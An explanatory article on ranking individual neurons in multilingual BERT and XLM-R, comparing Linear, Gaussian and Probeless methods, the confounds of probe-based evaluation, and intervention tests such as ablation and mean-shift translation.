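# Probeless neuron ranking and the pitfalls of analyzing individual neurons in language models

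## Three ways to rank neurons for a grammatical property

Probeless is a method for ranking the neurons of a language model by how strongly they respond to a grammatical property such as tense or gender. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) introduced it in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, where they also criticized how researchers usually look for such neurons. Researchers usually train a small classifier to predict the property, use it to rank the neurons, and then grade the ranking by how accurately the same classifier predicts the property from the top-ranked neurons alone. Antverg and Belinkov found that this grade doesn't reliably measure the ranking, because a good classifier can make up for a bad ranking, and that high-ranked neurons aren't reliably ones the model itself relies on. Probeless, which trains no classifier, usually came last when a classifier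 did the grading, but mostly came first when they changed the top-ranked neurons and watched the model's output.

The models they studied, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, learned from text in many languages to fill in missing words. Each model passes a word through a stack of layers and computes 768 numbers for it at each layer. These numbers form a vector, the word's *representation* at that layer, and each number is a *neuron*. (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) use the word "neuron" more broadly in their survey, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, for one dimension of the output of any component.) An *attribute* is the property someone is looking for, such as tense, and its *labels* are its possible values, such as past and present. A *probe* is a separate classifier that researchers train to predict the attribute from the representations, while the language model stays fixed.

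Antverg and Belinkov used grammatically annotated sentences in nine languages, including Arabic, Finnish, Hindi and Spanish, and studied 13 attributes in layers 2, 7 and 12. Not every language marks every attribute, so this gave 156 *settings*, each a combination of language, attribute and layer. A shorter workshop version, *Are All Neurons Created Equal?*, presents the same three rankings for multilingual BERT only and proposes them as a debugging aid that could help a developer see how gender is distributed across a model's neurons and judge how hard a gender bias would be to reduce.

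Control of this kind is one reason to look for individual neurons. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) reports early success at switching a translation system's output between past and present by manipulating its tense neurons, and suggests doing the same for polite and familiar address in German. Another reason is pruning, since engineers may be able to remove neurons that contribute little. Some researchers simply want to know whether a model keeps a property in a few neurons or spreads it over many. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) found that in multilingual BERT, using more than about 35 of the 768 neurons helped little, on average. Two neurons could largely separate English past from present. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues,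 2020) also found that small sets of neurons predict linguistic properties, and that word forms need fewer neurons than syntax. Findings like these depend on how the neurons are chosen, so a flaw in the selection method, or in how people evaluate it, can affect the findings too.

### What a ranking is, and why nobody has the best one

A neuron ranking is an ordering of all d neurons, where d is 768 here. Its top k is the first k neurons in that ordering. Antverg and Belinkov describe the ideal ranking as one whose top k is, for every k, the most informative set of k neurons.

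There are 768! possible orderings of 768 neurons, a number with 1,885 digits. Even choosing a set of just ten neurons leaves about 2 × 10²² possibilities. The general problem of choosing the best subset is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. An ideal ranking may not even exist, because two neurons that complement each other can beat every pair that includes the best single neuron, but any set taken from the top of a ranking must include the neuron ranked first. Every method in use is therefore an approximation, and the three below approximate in different ways.

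### Linear: sort by the weights of a classifier

The Linear method, from Dalvi and colleagues, runs the language model on annotated text and records each word's representation and label. It then fits a logistic regression classifier to predict the label from the representation. The classifier gives every neuron one weight per label, adds up the weighted neuron values into a score for each label, and turns the scores into probabilities. A neuron with a large weight, positive or negative, moves the prediction a lot, so the method treats the size of the weight as the neuron's importance.

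What makes the weights usable for ranking is an extra term in the training loss, the elastic-net penalty:

λ₁ · (sum of absolute weights) + λ₂ · (sum of squared weights)

The absolute-value part pushes most weights to zero, so that a few neurons stand out. Alone, it tends to keep one neuron from a correlated group and discard the rest. The squared part counteracts this by spreading weight across the group. Dalvi and colleagues wanted both effects because they expected to find single specialized neurons as well as properties that many neurons carry together.

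With more than two labels, several lists of weights must be merged into one ranking. For each label, the original algorithm takes the top neurons that make up the first few percent of that label's total weight. It pools these neurons, then raises the percentage and repeats. Antverg and Belinkov observed that this gave every label an equal share of places in the ranking. If label A has ten important neurons and label B has only two, each gets five of the first ten places, so three neurons that are useless for B rank above five that are useful for A. Under the published description, though, a label with its weight in two neurons should reach the threshold with fewer neurons than a label that spreads it over ten, so the equal split may come from the code. Antverg and Belinkov instead average each neuron's absolute weights over all labels and sort by the average, which worked better in their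 early experiments. For an attribute with two labels, the change should hardly matter, because the penalty gives the two labels weights of equal size and opposite sign.

Weights are an unreliable measure of importance, though. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues point out that weights depend on correlations between neurons, on how much each neuron varies, and on the penalty. A neuron whose values span a tiny range needs a large weight to have much effect, and the penalty discourages large weights. The survey by Sajjad and colleagues mentions a partial remedy, rescaling every neuron to the same mean and spread before training the probe.

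### Gaussian: add whichever neuron helps most

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues built their method to avoid weights altogether and select neurons by how well a probe predicts with them. The natural way to do this is greedy. Try each neuron alone and keep the best, then try each remaining neuron together with that one and keep the best partner, and so on. With an ordinary probe every trial means training a new classifier, which they put at roughly 38,400 trainings to pick 50 neurons for one attribute. (Antverg and Belinkov write that a greedy search with the Linear probe would take d! trainings. That overstates it: ranking all 768 neurons greedily takes 768 + 767 + … + 1 = 295,296, which is still far too many to be practical across 156 settings.)

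A Gaussian model needs to be fitted only once and can then score any subset of neurons with little computation. For each label, the method fits a multivariate normal distribution to the representations of the words with that label. The distribution has a mean for every neuron and a covariance matrix that records how much each neuron varies and how neurons vary together. To classify a word, the method calculates the probability density of its representation under each label's distribution, multiplies it by how common the label is, and picks the label with the highest result. The probe for a subset of neurons uses only their part of the full distribution. For neurons 5, 80 and 301, this means their three means and the matching three-by-three block of the covariance matrix. The subset's score is the log-likelihood that its probe assigns to the correct labels of words not used in the fitting.

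*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) notes that this method assumes that activations follow a Gaussian distribution and that a greedy search is good enough. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues concede that the first assumption is unlikely to hold in general. They show two dimensions of fastText, an older system of word vectors, that are informative about Portuguese number but do not look jointly Gaussian. Their method did not pick that pair.

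### Probeless: subtract the averages

Probeless has no classifier to train. For each label z, it averages the representations of all words with that label. The result, q(z), is a vector with one mean per neuron. It then scores the neurons by

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where the sum runs over pairs of labels and the subtraction and absolute value apply to each neuron separately. Sorting the neurons from the highest score to the lowest gives the ranking. The name can mislead slightly: the method needs no probe, but it needs labelled words just as much as the other two.

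Here is a made-up example with three neurons and four English verbs.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| walked | 0.9 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| slept | 1.1 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| walks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| sleeps | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| **q(past)** | 1.0 | −0.3 | 2.1 |
| **q(present)** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| **difference** | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The ranking is A, B, C. Neuron C comes last even though it has the highest values, because they are nearly the same in both tenses. B rises in the present tense while A falls, but the direction of the change doesn't affect the ranking.

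With three labels, such as first, second and third person, a neuron's three pairwise differences always add up to twice the distance between its highest and lowest mean, so the middle mean doesn't affect the score. A neuron that cleanly separates all three persons gets the same score as one that only separates first person from the other two, if the distance between the highest and lowest mean is the same for both.

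### Two cases that break it

Probeless scores each neuron separately, using only its averages, so it doesn't account for how much a neuron varies around those averages or how neurons vary together. Both omissions can make the ranking worse, as two invented examples show.

Suppose neuron D averages 2 for past-tense words and 0 for present-tense words, with a standard deviation of 4 in each tense. Neuron E averages 0.5 for past tense and 0 for present tense, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. Probeless puts D first because its gap between the averages is larger. But if the values are bell-shaped and the tenses equally common, the best cut-off on D classifies about 60 percent of words correctly, and the best cut-off on E about 99 percent. The Gaussian ranking would put E first, and so would the Linear ranking, unless a heavy penalty kept E's weight down.

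Now suppose neuron F is +1 for past and −1 for present, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3, and neuron G contains only that same noise. F alone predicts tense correctly for about 63 percent of words, and G alone is useless. Subtracting G from F cancels the noise and leaves a perfect indicator of tense. Probeless gives G a score of zero and ranks it last. A Linear probe gives F and G weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the Linear ranking places them side by side. The Gaussian ranking also selects G, but only after it has selected F.

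Whether G should rank high depends on the purpose of the ranking. G is valuable for predicting tense, so Probeless misses a useful neuron if prediction is the goal. But G's values don't change with tense, so Linear is wrong to rank it high if the goal is to find neurons whose values do.

Both examples are special cases of one formula. If the activations for each tense are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear weights are Σ⁻¹(q(past) − q(present)). When all neurons vary equally and independently, Σ⁻¹ multiplies every difference by the same factor, so sorting by weights gives exactly the Probeless ranking. Neurons D and E have different variances, which are diagonal entries of Σ, while neurons F and G are correlated, so the off-diagonal entries for that pair are nonzero.

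The best evidence on how often real neurons behave like this comes from a different kind of neuron, the hidden units inside the feed-forward blocks of Pythia, a family of English-centred text generators. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of choosing up to eight of these neurons for sparse probes, which are classifiers restricted to a handful of neurons. It tested over 100 features and measured F1, which combines precision and recall. Mean difference scored 0.832 with one neuron and 0.890 with eight. The F-statistic divides the variation between classes by the variation within them, so it should rank E above D, but its scores were within 0.001 of those for mean difference at every probe size. This suggests that spread seldom matters much. However, the comparison included only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences in each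 layer, so a neuron like E could have been excluded beforehand.

In the same comparison, ranking by the weights of a full probe did worse than ranking by mean differences with one neuron (0.818) and two, but it moved ahead at three and reached 0.906 with eight. This would be expected if some neurons complement each other like F and G, but also if the neurons with the largest gaps are near-copies of each other, so that the fourth adds little to the first three. Mean differences ended about 0.016 lower in F1, but the method ran in 0.3 seconds, while the weight-based ranking took 7.8.

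Gurnee and colleagues chose hidden units because each one passes through its own nonlinear function, which gives a model some incentive to line up meaningful features with single units. The running vector that passes from layer to layer has no such step, and they see no reason to expect features to line up with its individual entries. BERT's 768-number representations are much closer to that running vector, so the same concern applies to ranking their entries. A ranking may still be useful, but a property could lie along a direction that mixes hundreds of entries, in which case all three methods would be ranking parts of it.

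Researchers still use mean differences, sometimes with a correction. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which selects learned features instead of neurons, divides each feature by its average nonzero magnitude before comparing the class means. The same correction would give D a score of roughly 0.6 and E a score of roughly 1.7, and so rank E first.

### Where the rankings agree

Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 neurons of different rankings in multilingual BERT. Two random sets of 100 neurons out of 768 would share 13 on average (100 × 100 / 768). In layer 7, the Probeless rankings for number in Spanish and number in French have 70 of their top 100 neurons in common. Several other attributes show large overlaps between languages. The Linear rankings overlap less, and the Gaussian rankings almost not at all. They suggest the lack of overlap may be a weakness of the Gaussian method.

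A greedy method would look inconsistent even if two languages stored number in the same neurons. Once it has taken one neuron from a group of near-copies, the others add almost nothing, so small accidents in the data decide which one it takes. Probeless, by contrast, takes all the copies. It also favours neurons with a wide range of values, which could rank high for many attributes in many languages whatever they encode. Range alone can't explain the pattern in multilingual BERT, where some pairs of rankings overlap less than expected by chance. No pair does in XLM-R, which Antverg and Belinkov read as a sign that some of its neurons encode several attributes at once, but a few neurons with very large values would produce the same result.

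Work with other methods also finds some sharing, though less than 70 in 100. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) trained a different kind of probe on 43 languages and compared the top 50 neurons in the last layer across languages. On average, about 20 percent overlapped, compared with the 6 or 7 percent expected by chance in a 768-neuron layer. Number was among the most widely shared attributes. In multilingual BERT, its overlap was statistically significant for 40 percent of language pairs, against 15 percent for gender and 8 percent for tense. Closely related languages shared more, so relatively high overlap is to be expected for number in Spanish and French.

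The amount of sharing also depends on what the ranking measures. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) ranks neurons by their effect on whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and reports that languages rarely share those neurons in masked models such as multilingual BERT. A review of the evidence in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) finds support for both shared and language-specific mechanisms, and describes when each arises as the open question.

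Within a single setting, the three methods agree more than expected by chance. Three random top 100s would share 1.69 neurons on average, and the real rankings share more than that in all 156 settings. This is a weak test, but it means that some neurons rank highly under all three methods. In most settings, Linear and Probeless overlap the most. Antverg and Belinkov find this reasonable, since both methods look for neurons that separate the classes, while the Gaussian method selects on predictive performance alone. By the formula with Σ⁻¹, the more the Linear and Probeless rankings coincide, the less the differences in spread and the correlations between neurons affect the order.

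## Separating the quality of a probe from the quality of a ranking

Antverg and Belinkov object to the usual test of a neuron ranking, which measures a probe's accuracy on the top k neurons, because that accuracy depends on both the probe and the ranking. A mediocre probe can score higher than a better one if its neurons are well chosen, and a good probe can make up for a bad ranking. If the Gaussian method scores higher than the Linear method when each is graded by its own probe, we can't tell from the scores whether its ranking, its probe or both are responsible.

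*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* separates the quality of a probe from the quality of a ranking by pairing every ranking with both probes. Comparing rankings with the same probe rules out the probe as the cause of a difference in accuracy, and comparing probes with the same ranking rules out the choice of neurons.

### Two probes, seven rankings

The two probes were Linear and Gaussian. The seven rankings were Linear, Gaussian and Probeless, the same three in reverse, and a random order. For each of the 14 combinations, Antverg and Belinkov measured accuracy with up to 150 neurons in all 156 settings of multilingual BERT, then repeated the experiment on XLM-R. They dropped any label with fewer than 100 distinct words in any part of the data. This mostly removed function words and made it harder for a probe to do well by memorizing.

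If accuracy depended only on the ranking, the three proper rankings would always beat the random order, and the random order would always beat the reversed rankings, whichever probe was used. This pattern held in almost half the settings. In a second group, the Gaussian probe with a random or even a reversed ranking beat the Linear probe with its own ranking, once there were enough neurons. In a third group, the Linear probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the Gaussian probe with its own ranking. In both of these groups, someone who compared only the final accuracies could rate a deliberately bad ranking above a proper one.

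Antverg and Belinkov used a clustering algorithm to sort the settings into these groups and set it to find three, so the number of groups was partly their choice. The reversals do not depend on how the settings are grouped. Results on XLM-R were very similar, and most settings showed the same pattern in both models.

### Why the Gaussian probe does so well, and sometimes so badly

A probe can score well by memorizing which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe does this. In a control task, every word type gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. The labels don't depend on grammar, so the probe has to identify the word and memorize its label. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

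Hewitt and Liang tried this on English parts of speech, using representations from ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe is practically equal to the first on the real task but much better at memorizing.

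Antverg and Belinkov found that, beyond a certain number of neurons, the Linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian probe in every setting, regardless of the ranking. They conclude that the Gaussian probe memorizes words. The part-of-speech results fit this explanation, because many part-of-speech labels, such as pronoun and determiner, cover a small fixed set of words that a probe can memorize, and in most part-of-speech settings the Gaussian probe outperforms the Linear probe even with a bad ranking.

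Low selectivity shows that a probe *can* memorize, but not that it did so on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for being unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe is a pure memorizer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. It reports a probe that reached 74 percent on a control task even though other tests suggested that the probe itself learned little. Some of that accuracy may come from the representations, since they contain information about word identity.

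Part of the Gaussian probe's lead may also be legitimate. It fits a separate covariance matrix for each label, so unlike the Linear probe, it can use a neuron whose average activation is the same for past and present tense but whose spread differs. Accuracy gained this way reflects real information about tense, although it still comes from the probe rather than the ranking.

Where the Gaussian probe does badly, its accuracy stalls early and can fall as more neurons are added, sometimes below the score for always guessing the most common label. Russian animacy in layer 2 of XLM-R is one such setting. Antverg and Belinkov blame the probe's assumption that neuron values are normally distributed. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had already noted that some settings have few or no neurons that are both informative and Gaussian-distributed, so the probe fits the wrong distribution to the informative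 ones. Overfitting may also contribute, because with 150 neurons the Gaussian probe estimates 11,475 parameters per label (150 means and 11,325 variances and covariances), compared with 151 for the Linear probe.

### The better ranking depends on the grader

Antverg and Belinkov also ran significance tests across settings with 10, 50 and 150 neurons. The table lists the three rankings from best to worst, and each difference between adjacent rankings is statistically significant.

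| Neurons | Graded by the Linear probe | Graded by the Gaussian probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gaussian, Probeless, Linear | Gaussian, Probeless, Linear |
| 50 | Linear, Gaussian, Probeless | Gaussian, Linear, Probeless |
| 150 | Linear, Probeless, Gaussian | Gaussian, Linear, Probeless |

With 50 or 150 neurons, each probe does best with its own ranking. So whether the Linear or the Gaussian ranking is better at these sizes depends on the probe, which is the clearest example of the first pitfall.

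With ten neurons, both probes do better with the Gaussian ranking than with the Linear one. A bias towards its own ranking can't explain the Linear probe's result. Antverg and Belinkov give two reasons why the Gaussian ranking's advantage fades as the number of neurons, k, grows. The Gaussian method's greedy search tries every neuron as its first choice, but after that it covers a shrinking share of the possible sets. It also skips informative neurons that aren't Gaussian-distributed, because adding them doesn't improve the Gaussian probe's predictions. They summarize the method as good at finding a few informative neurons but likely to miss the rest.

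They describe Probeless as decent but usually worse than the Linear and Gaussian rankings. It has no probe of its own, so it lacks the advantage that each of the others has on its own probe. Even so, it beats the Linear ranking with ten neurons on both probes, and the Gaussian ranking with 150 neurons on the Linear probe.

The probing test is confounded, but it still provides some evidence about the rankings. Across settings, each probe did significantly better with any of the three rankings than with a random order, and better with a random order than with a reversed ranking. All three methods therefore tend to put informative neurons above uninformative ones. This is a weak test, however, because a ranking can pass it by putting the useless neurons at the bottom, even if the order near the top is poor.

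### How far random neurons get

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues measured how well a probe does without a ranking. They trained linear probes to tell words with a given part of speech from an equal number of other words, so guessing would score 0.5. With 100 random neurons from a layer of BERT, accuracy averaged 0.92. The top 100 from Probeless gave 0.96, and the best ranking they tested gave 0.98. The gaps were wider with 30 neurons, where random neurons gave 0.81, Probeless 0.92 and the best ranking 0.95.

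They take the high random score as a sign that the probe memorizes. It could equally mean that information about parts of speech is spread over so many neurons that any 100 contain plenty of it. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) supports the second reading, though for a different property. It predicts whether a chat model is about to give a false answer, using the hidden units of the model's feed-forward blocks as neurons. It ranks these by differences between class means, much as Probeless does, but weights them by how strongly each neuron feeds into the next layer. Its measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random false answer than to a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing.

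With several thousand neurons, random sets slightly beat top-ranked sets in all three models tested (0.768 against 0.753 in Llama 3 8B, for example). The lowest-ranked neurons scored 0.51 to 0.52, close to guessing. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the top-ranked neurons beat random neurons from the same layers at every set size tested from 4 to 256, with the largest margins in the smallest sets. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical models, where random sets caught up with selected ones at around 300 neurons.

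Probing accuracy is thus most informative about a ranking when k is small, which is a reason to give Antverg and Belinkov's ten-neuron results more weight than their 150-neuron results.

### Scoring rankings by agreement

Nobody has a list of the correct neurons to check a ranking against. For small k, a partial substitute is the algorithm Gurnee and colleagues used to find a provably optimal classifier restricted to k neurons, which could show how far a ranking's top k falls short. But to save computation, they ran it only on neurons that already had large mean differences. Also, the best set for one kind of probe may not be the best for another.

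Fan and colleagues scored each ranking method by how much other methods agree with it, instead of using a probe to evaluate it. They compared six methods, including the Linear ranking, which they call LCA. Lasso and Ridge also rank neurons by the weights of a linear probe, but Lasso penalizes only the absolute weights and Ridge only the squared weights. Another method, IoU, measures how often a neuron's high values coincide with the property.

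Their main score, NeuronVote, measures how closely a method's top neurons match a consensus of the other methods. Each of the other methods gives the most points to its first-ranked neuron, fewer to its second, and so on, and the totals determine the consensus list. The score is the number of neurons that the method's top set shares with the consensus, divided by the number that appear in either. For parts of speech in BERT, the scores averaged over top sets of 10, 30 and 50 neurons were 0.532 for Probeless, 0.514 for LCA, 0.473 for Lasso, 0.169 for Gaussian and 0.021 for a random order.

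Fan and colleagues' results don't quite support their statement that Probeless scores highest in every layer and model. Their full results for BERT have LCA ahead in nine of 13 layers, mostly by small margins, such as 0.501 against 0.497 in layer 1. Probeless is well ahead only in the last layer (0.515 against 0.391), and over all 13 layers the two are about tied, averaging 0.535 and 0.533. For semantic tags, LCA also leads in two of the three BERT layers they report. In RoBERTa and XLM-R, Probeless leads in every layer for parts of speech.

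A method's score also depends on which other methods vote. Fan and colleagues warn that a group of similar methods can outvote a different one, and that a method that found an entirely different set of good neurons would score badly. Three of their six methods are versions of the same linear probe, and LCA and Lasso share up to 64 percent of their top neurons. When Fan and colleagues varied the voting methods, LCA beat Probeless in only three of 15 combinations, all three of which included Lasso. So the votes of similar methods raise LCA's score, but the high score of Probeless doesn't depend on them.

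None of the voting methods closely resembles the Gaussian ranking. The Gaussian ranking also skips near-copies of neurons, which lowers its agreement with methods that pick several of them, even when its choice is as good as theirs. Its low score therefore means that it is different, not necessarily that it is worse. Agreement is also a limited measure for every method, because six methods could all pick neurons that carry a property even if the model uses none of those neurons.

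### Hallucination neurons: good detection, unstable selection

The difference between a good probe and a good selection of neurons matters for a prominent recent claim. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than one in a thousand feed-forward neurons are enough to predict when a language model will hallucinate (give a fluent but false answer). They trained a linear probe with only the absolute-value penalty and kept the neurons with positive weights. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, these neurons predicted hallucinations on TriviaQA with 76.9 percent accuracy, compared with 62.0 percent for the same number of random neurons.

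*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on the same model with stricter labelling and replicated the detection result. From 348,160 neurons, the probe selected nine for TriviaQA (AUROC 0.811), eight for biomedical questions (0.974) and four for general web questions (0.628).

The selection of particular neurons was much less secure. For these checks, Cavus and colleagues used a separate TriviaQA run that had selected ten neurons. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. The paper gives no matching count for random neurons, so the selected ones may not be unusual in this, but the probe clearly had close substitutes to choose from. When they replaced the absolute-value penalty with a squared one and took the same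 number of top neurons, only one of the ten, two of the eight and none of the four reappeared. That overlap is still far more than chance would produce among 348,160 neurons, but the choice of penalty decided most of the list.

Refitting the probe on resampled data also changed which neurons it selected. On average, two selections for the same dataset shared between 45 and 69 percent of the neurons that appeared in either. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, measured a similar overlap of 47 percent across five other models when they changed only the random seed. With this penalty and so many correlated neurons, a probe can detect hallucinations reliably even though the neurons it selects change from one fit to the next.

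Cavus and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers. When they set the nine TriviaQA neurons to zero, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. With random neurons from the same layers, it fell to 48.2 percent, so only about one point of the 2.4-point drop is specific to the selected neurons. They report the effect as significant, but their test compares the altered model only with the normal one, not with the random-neuron version. The drop is also surprising, because removing neurons that promote false answers should raise accuracy if it has any effect. One possible reason is that they kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, which can include neurons that are more active when the model answers correctly.

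## Testing which neurons the model uses by changing their values

A probe's accuracy measures *encoded* information, which is information that someone can predict from a representation. *Used* information is information in the representation that affects the model's output. The second pitfall Antverg and Belinkov describe is measuring encoded information to find out what the model uses.

A neuron can encode information that the model doesn't use. Suppose neuron 5 has high values for past-tense words and low values for present-tense words, but every weight that connects it to the later layers is zero. A probe can predict tense from neuron 5, but changing the neuron's value can't change the model's output.

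Something close to this happens in trained models. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes. The model computes a vector for each patch of the image and takes its answer from a separate summary vector. In the last layers, a linear probe could predict the total count from the vector of a single object patch with over 90 percent accuracy. But when Huang and Chang replaced that vector with one from an image with a different count, the model's answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but swapping the vector could change the answer. They tentatively suggest that by the last layers the summary vector no longer takes in information from the patches.

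### Removing a property from the whole representation

Antverg and Belinkov built on a method called amnesic probing, which removes a property from a representation and checks whether the model's output suffers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe to predict the property and then removed the part of the representation that lay along the probe's weight vector w:

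h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

They trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. With more than two labels, each round removes one direction per label. BERT then predicted the word from the altered representation. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

In BERT's last layer, a probe identified the first word of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common label. Removing this information meant removing 36 directions, which left word prediction practically unchanged (94.2 percent correct, up from 94.0). A probe also predicted parts of speech with 92 percent accuracy, but removing that information cut word prediction from 94.1 to 61.9 percent. Removing random directions cut it only to 89.7 percent. So a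 probe could find both properties in the last layer, but only the part-of-speech information there mattered to the output. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

The removal step can delete much more than the intended property. For grammatical relations such as subject and object, it removed 738 of 768 directions, leaving little other information. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment and found that removing random directions lowered accuracy even more than removing the grammatical relations, so the drop in accuracy wasn't evidence that BERT used those relations. They then removed only one direction per label, the difference between that label's mean and the mean of all other words. BERT predicted 79.5 percent of words correctly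 without these 41 directions, compared with 94.0 percent after removing 41 random ones. Probeless also uses differences between class means, so this result gives some reason to expect that such differences matter to the model. However, each of these directions mixes many neurons, so the result doesn't show that single neurons with large differences matter.

### The test for single neurons

Researchers had changed individual neurons before, including the tense neurons of a translation system. Antverg and Belinkov used such changes to grade neuron rankings, and checked whether the output changed in the intended attribute and in nothing else. Their test has four steps:

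1. Split the model after a chosen layer. The first part turns the words of a sentence into representations, and the second part turns representations into predicted words. For layer 12, the second part is only the output layer.
2. Run a sentence through the first part and take the representation h of every word that has the attribute.
3. Change the top k neurons of h and leave the others alone. The result is h′.
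4. Run the second part on h′ and compare the predicted word with the original one.

They didn't mask any words, so the model could see the word it had to predict. Elazar and colleagues also used unmasked words to measure the 94 percent for BERT, so most errors in a test like this should come from the intervention.

Antverg and Belinkov compared two ways of changing the neurons. *Ablation* sets the top k neurons to zero. *Translation*, which here means a shift in space and has nothing to do with translating languages, moves them from the mean of the word's current label z toward the mean of another label z′:

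h + α(q(z′) − q(z)), applied to the top k neurons only

Each neuron has its own coefficient α, which decreases on a logarithmic scale from β for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. The highest-ranked neurons therefore move the most. Hila Gonen and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of shift to change the language of a word, but they applied it to the whole representation, with one coefficient for all neurons.

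In the invented Probeless example, neuron A has the value 1.1 for "slept", and its means are 1.0 for past tense and 0.2 for present tense. With a coefficient of 1, translation toward the present subtracts the difference between the means, 0.8, and moves the neuron to 0.3, an ordinary present-tense value. With a coefficient of 8, it moves the neuron to 1.1 − 8 × 0.8 = −5.3, far below the neuron's values in either tense.

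Antverg and Belinkov set β to 8 after trying values from 1 to 12 on development data. Low values changed the attribute in few words, while high values changed it in more words but also caused more errors of other kinds.

### Counting the right kind of error

The *error rate* is the share of words that the model gets wrong after the intervention. A high error rate means that the changed neurons affect the output, but not that they are related to the attribute. Antverg and Belinkov therefore also measured *correct lemma, wrong value* (CLWV), the share of all predictions that keep the lemma, or dictionary form of the word, but change the attribute. For example, if an intervention on tense turns "makes" into "made", the prediction counts toward CLWV. The predictions "make", which is still present tense, and "prepared", which is a different verb, would count only toward the error rate.

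As k grows, CLWV under translation rises and then levels off or drops slightly, while the error rate keeps growing. Antverg and Belinkov take this as a sign that the additional neurons are unrelated to the attribute. They compare rankings at the *saturation point*, the first k after which CLWV grows by less than 5 percent at two measurements in a row. A good ranking reaches this point with few neurons, has a high CLWV there, and causes few other errors.

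CLWV requires a lemma and a label for each word the model outputs, but the annotated sentences only provide them for the original words. Antverg and Belinkov used spaCy, a software library for analysing text, to label the outputs. This limited the test to English, Spanish and French, the three of their nine languages that spaCy supported. They tested number and tense in all three languages, and gender in Spanish and French. Over three layers, this gave 24 settings, compared with 156 in the probing experiments. SpaCy's mistakes also affect the score, and some words, such as "put", which can be past or present, have no single correct label.

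### Why setting neurons to zero did so little

In most settings, Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero without affecting the output. In layers 7 and 12, the number was 200 to 300. When errors appeared, few were the intended kind. The model mostly predicted common words such as "and" and "if", and once 600 to 700 neurons were set to zero, it often produced meaningless punctuation. The results didn't differ clearly between rankings, and in some settings a reversed ranking did better than the original.

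Translation had a much larger effect than ablation. For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the top 50 Probeless neurons gave an error rate of 49 percent and a CLWV of 37 percent, so about three quarters of the errors were the right word in the wrong gender. Ablating the same 50 neurons gave an error rate of 1 percent and a CLWV of 0.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a model can keep performing well after information it uses is removed, because other parts of the representation may carry the same information or another pathway may take over. The ablation results therefore do not show that the model has no use for half its neurons.

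Setting a neuron to zero can also change it too little. In the invented example, neuron B averages −0.3 for past tense and 0.2 for present tense. Zero lies between these means, so ablation weakens the signal for one tense without creating a signal for the other. Neuron C averages 2.1 and 2.2, so zero is far from both, and any damage from ablating it is weak evidence about tense. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out more generally that zero is an arbitrary value for a model and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

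The clearest demonstration comes from *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), which looked for neurons whose typical values in one language differ from those in other languages. These neurons are hidden units in the feed-forward blocks of text generators, not entries of a representation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method selected 188 neurons for English. Setting them to zero raised the model's loss on English text by 0.011, lowering the probability it gave to the correct next token by about 1 percent on average. Setting each neuron to its mean over six other languages raised the loss by 1.466, lowering that probability by about 77 percent.

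On English text, these neurons' average value is only about half a standard deviation from zero, so zero is an ordinary English value for them. Their mean in the other languages is about 1.6 standard deviations from their English mean. The size of the shift alone doesn't explain the damage, because moving random neurons from the same layers equally far raised the loss by only 0.010.

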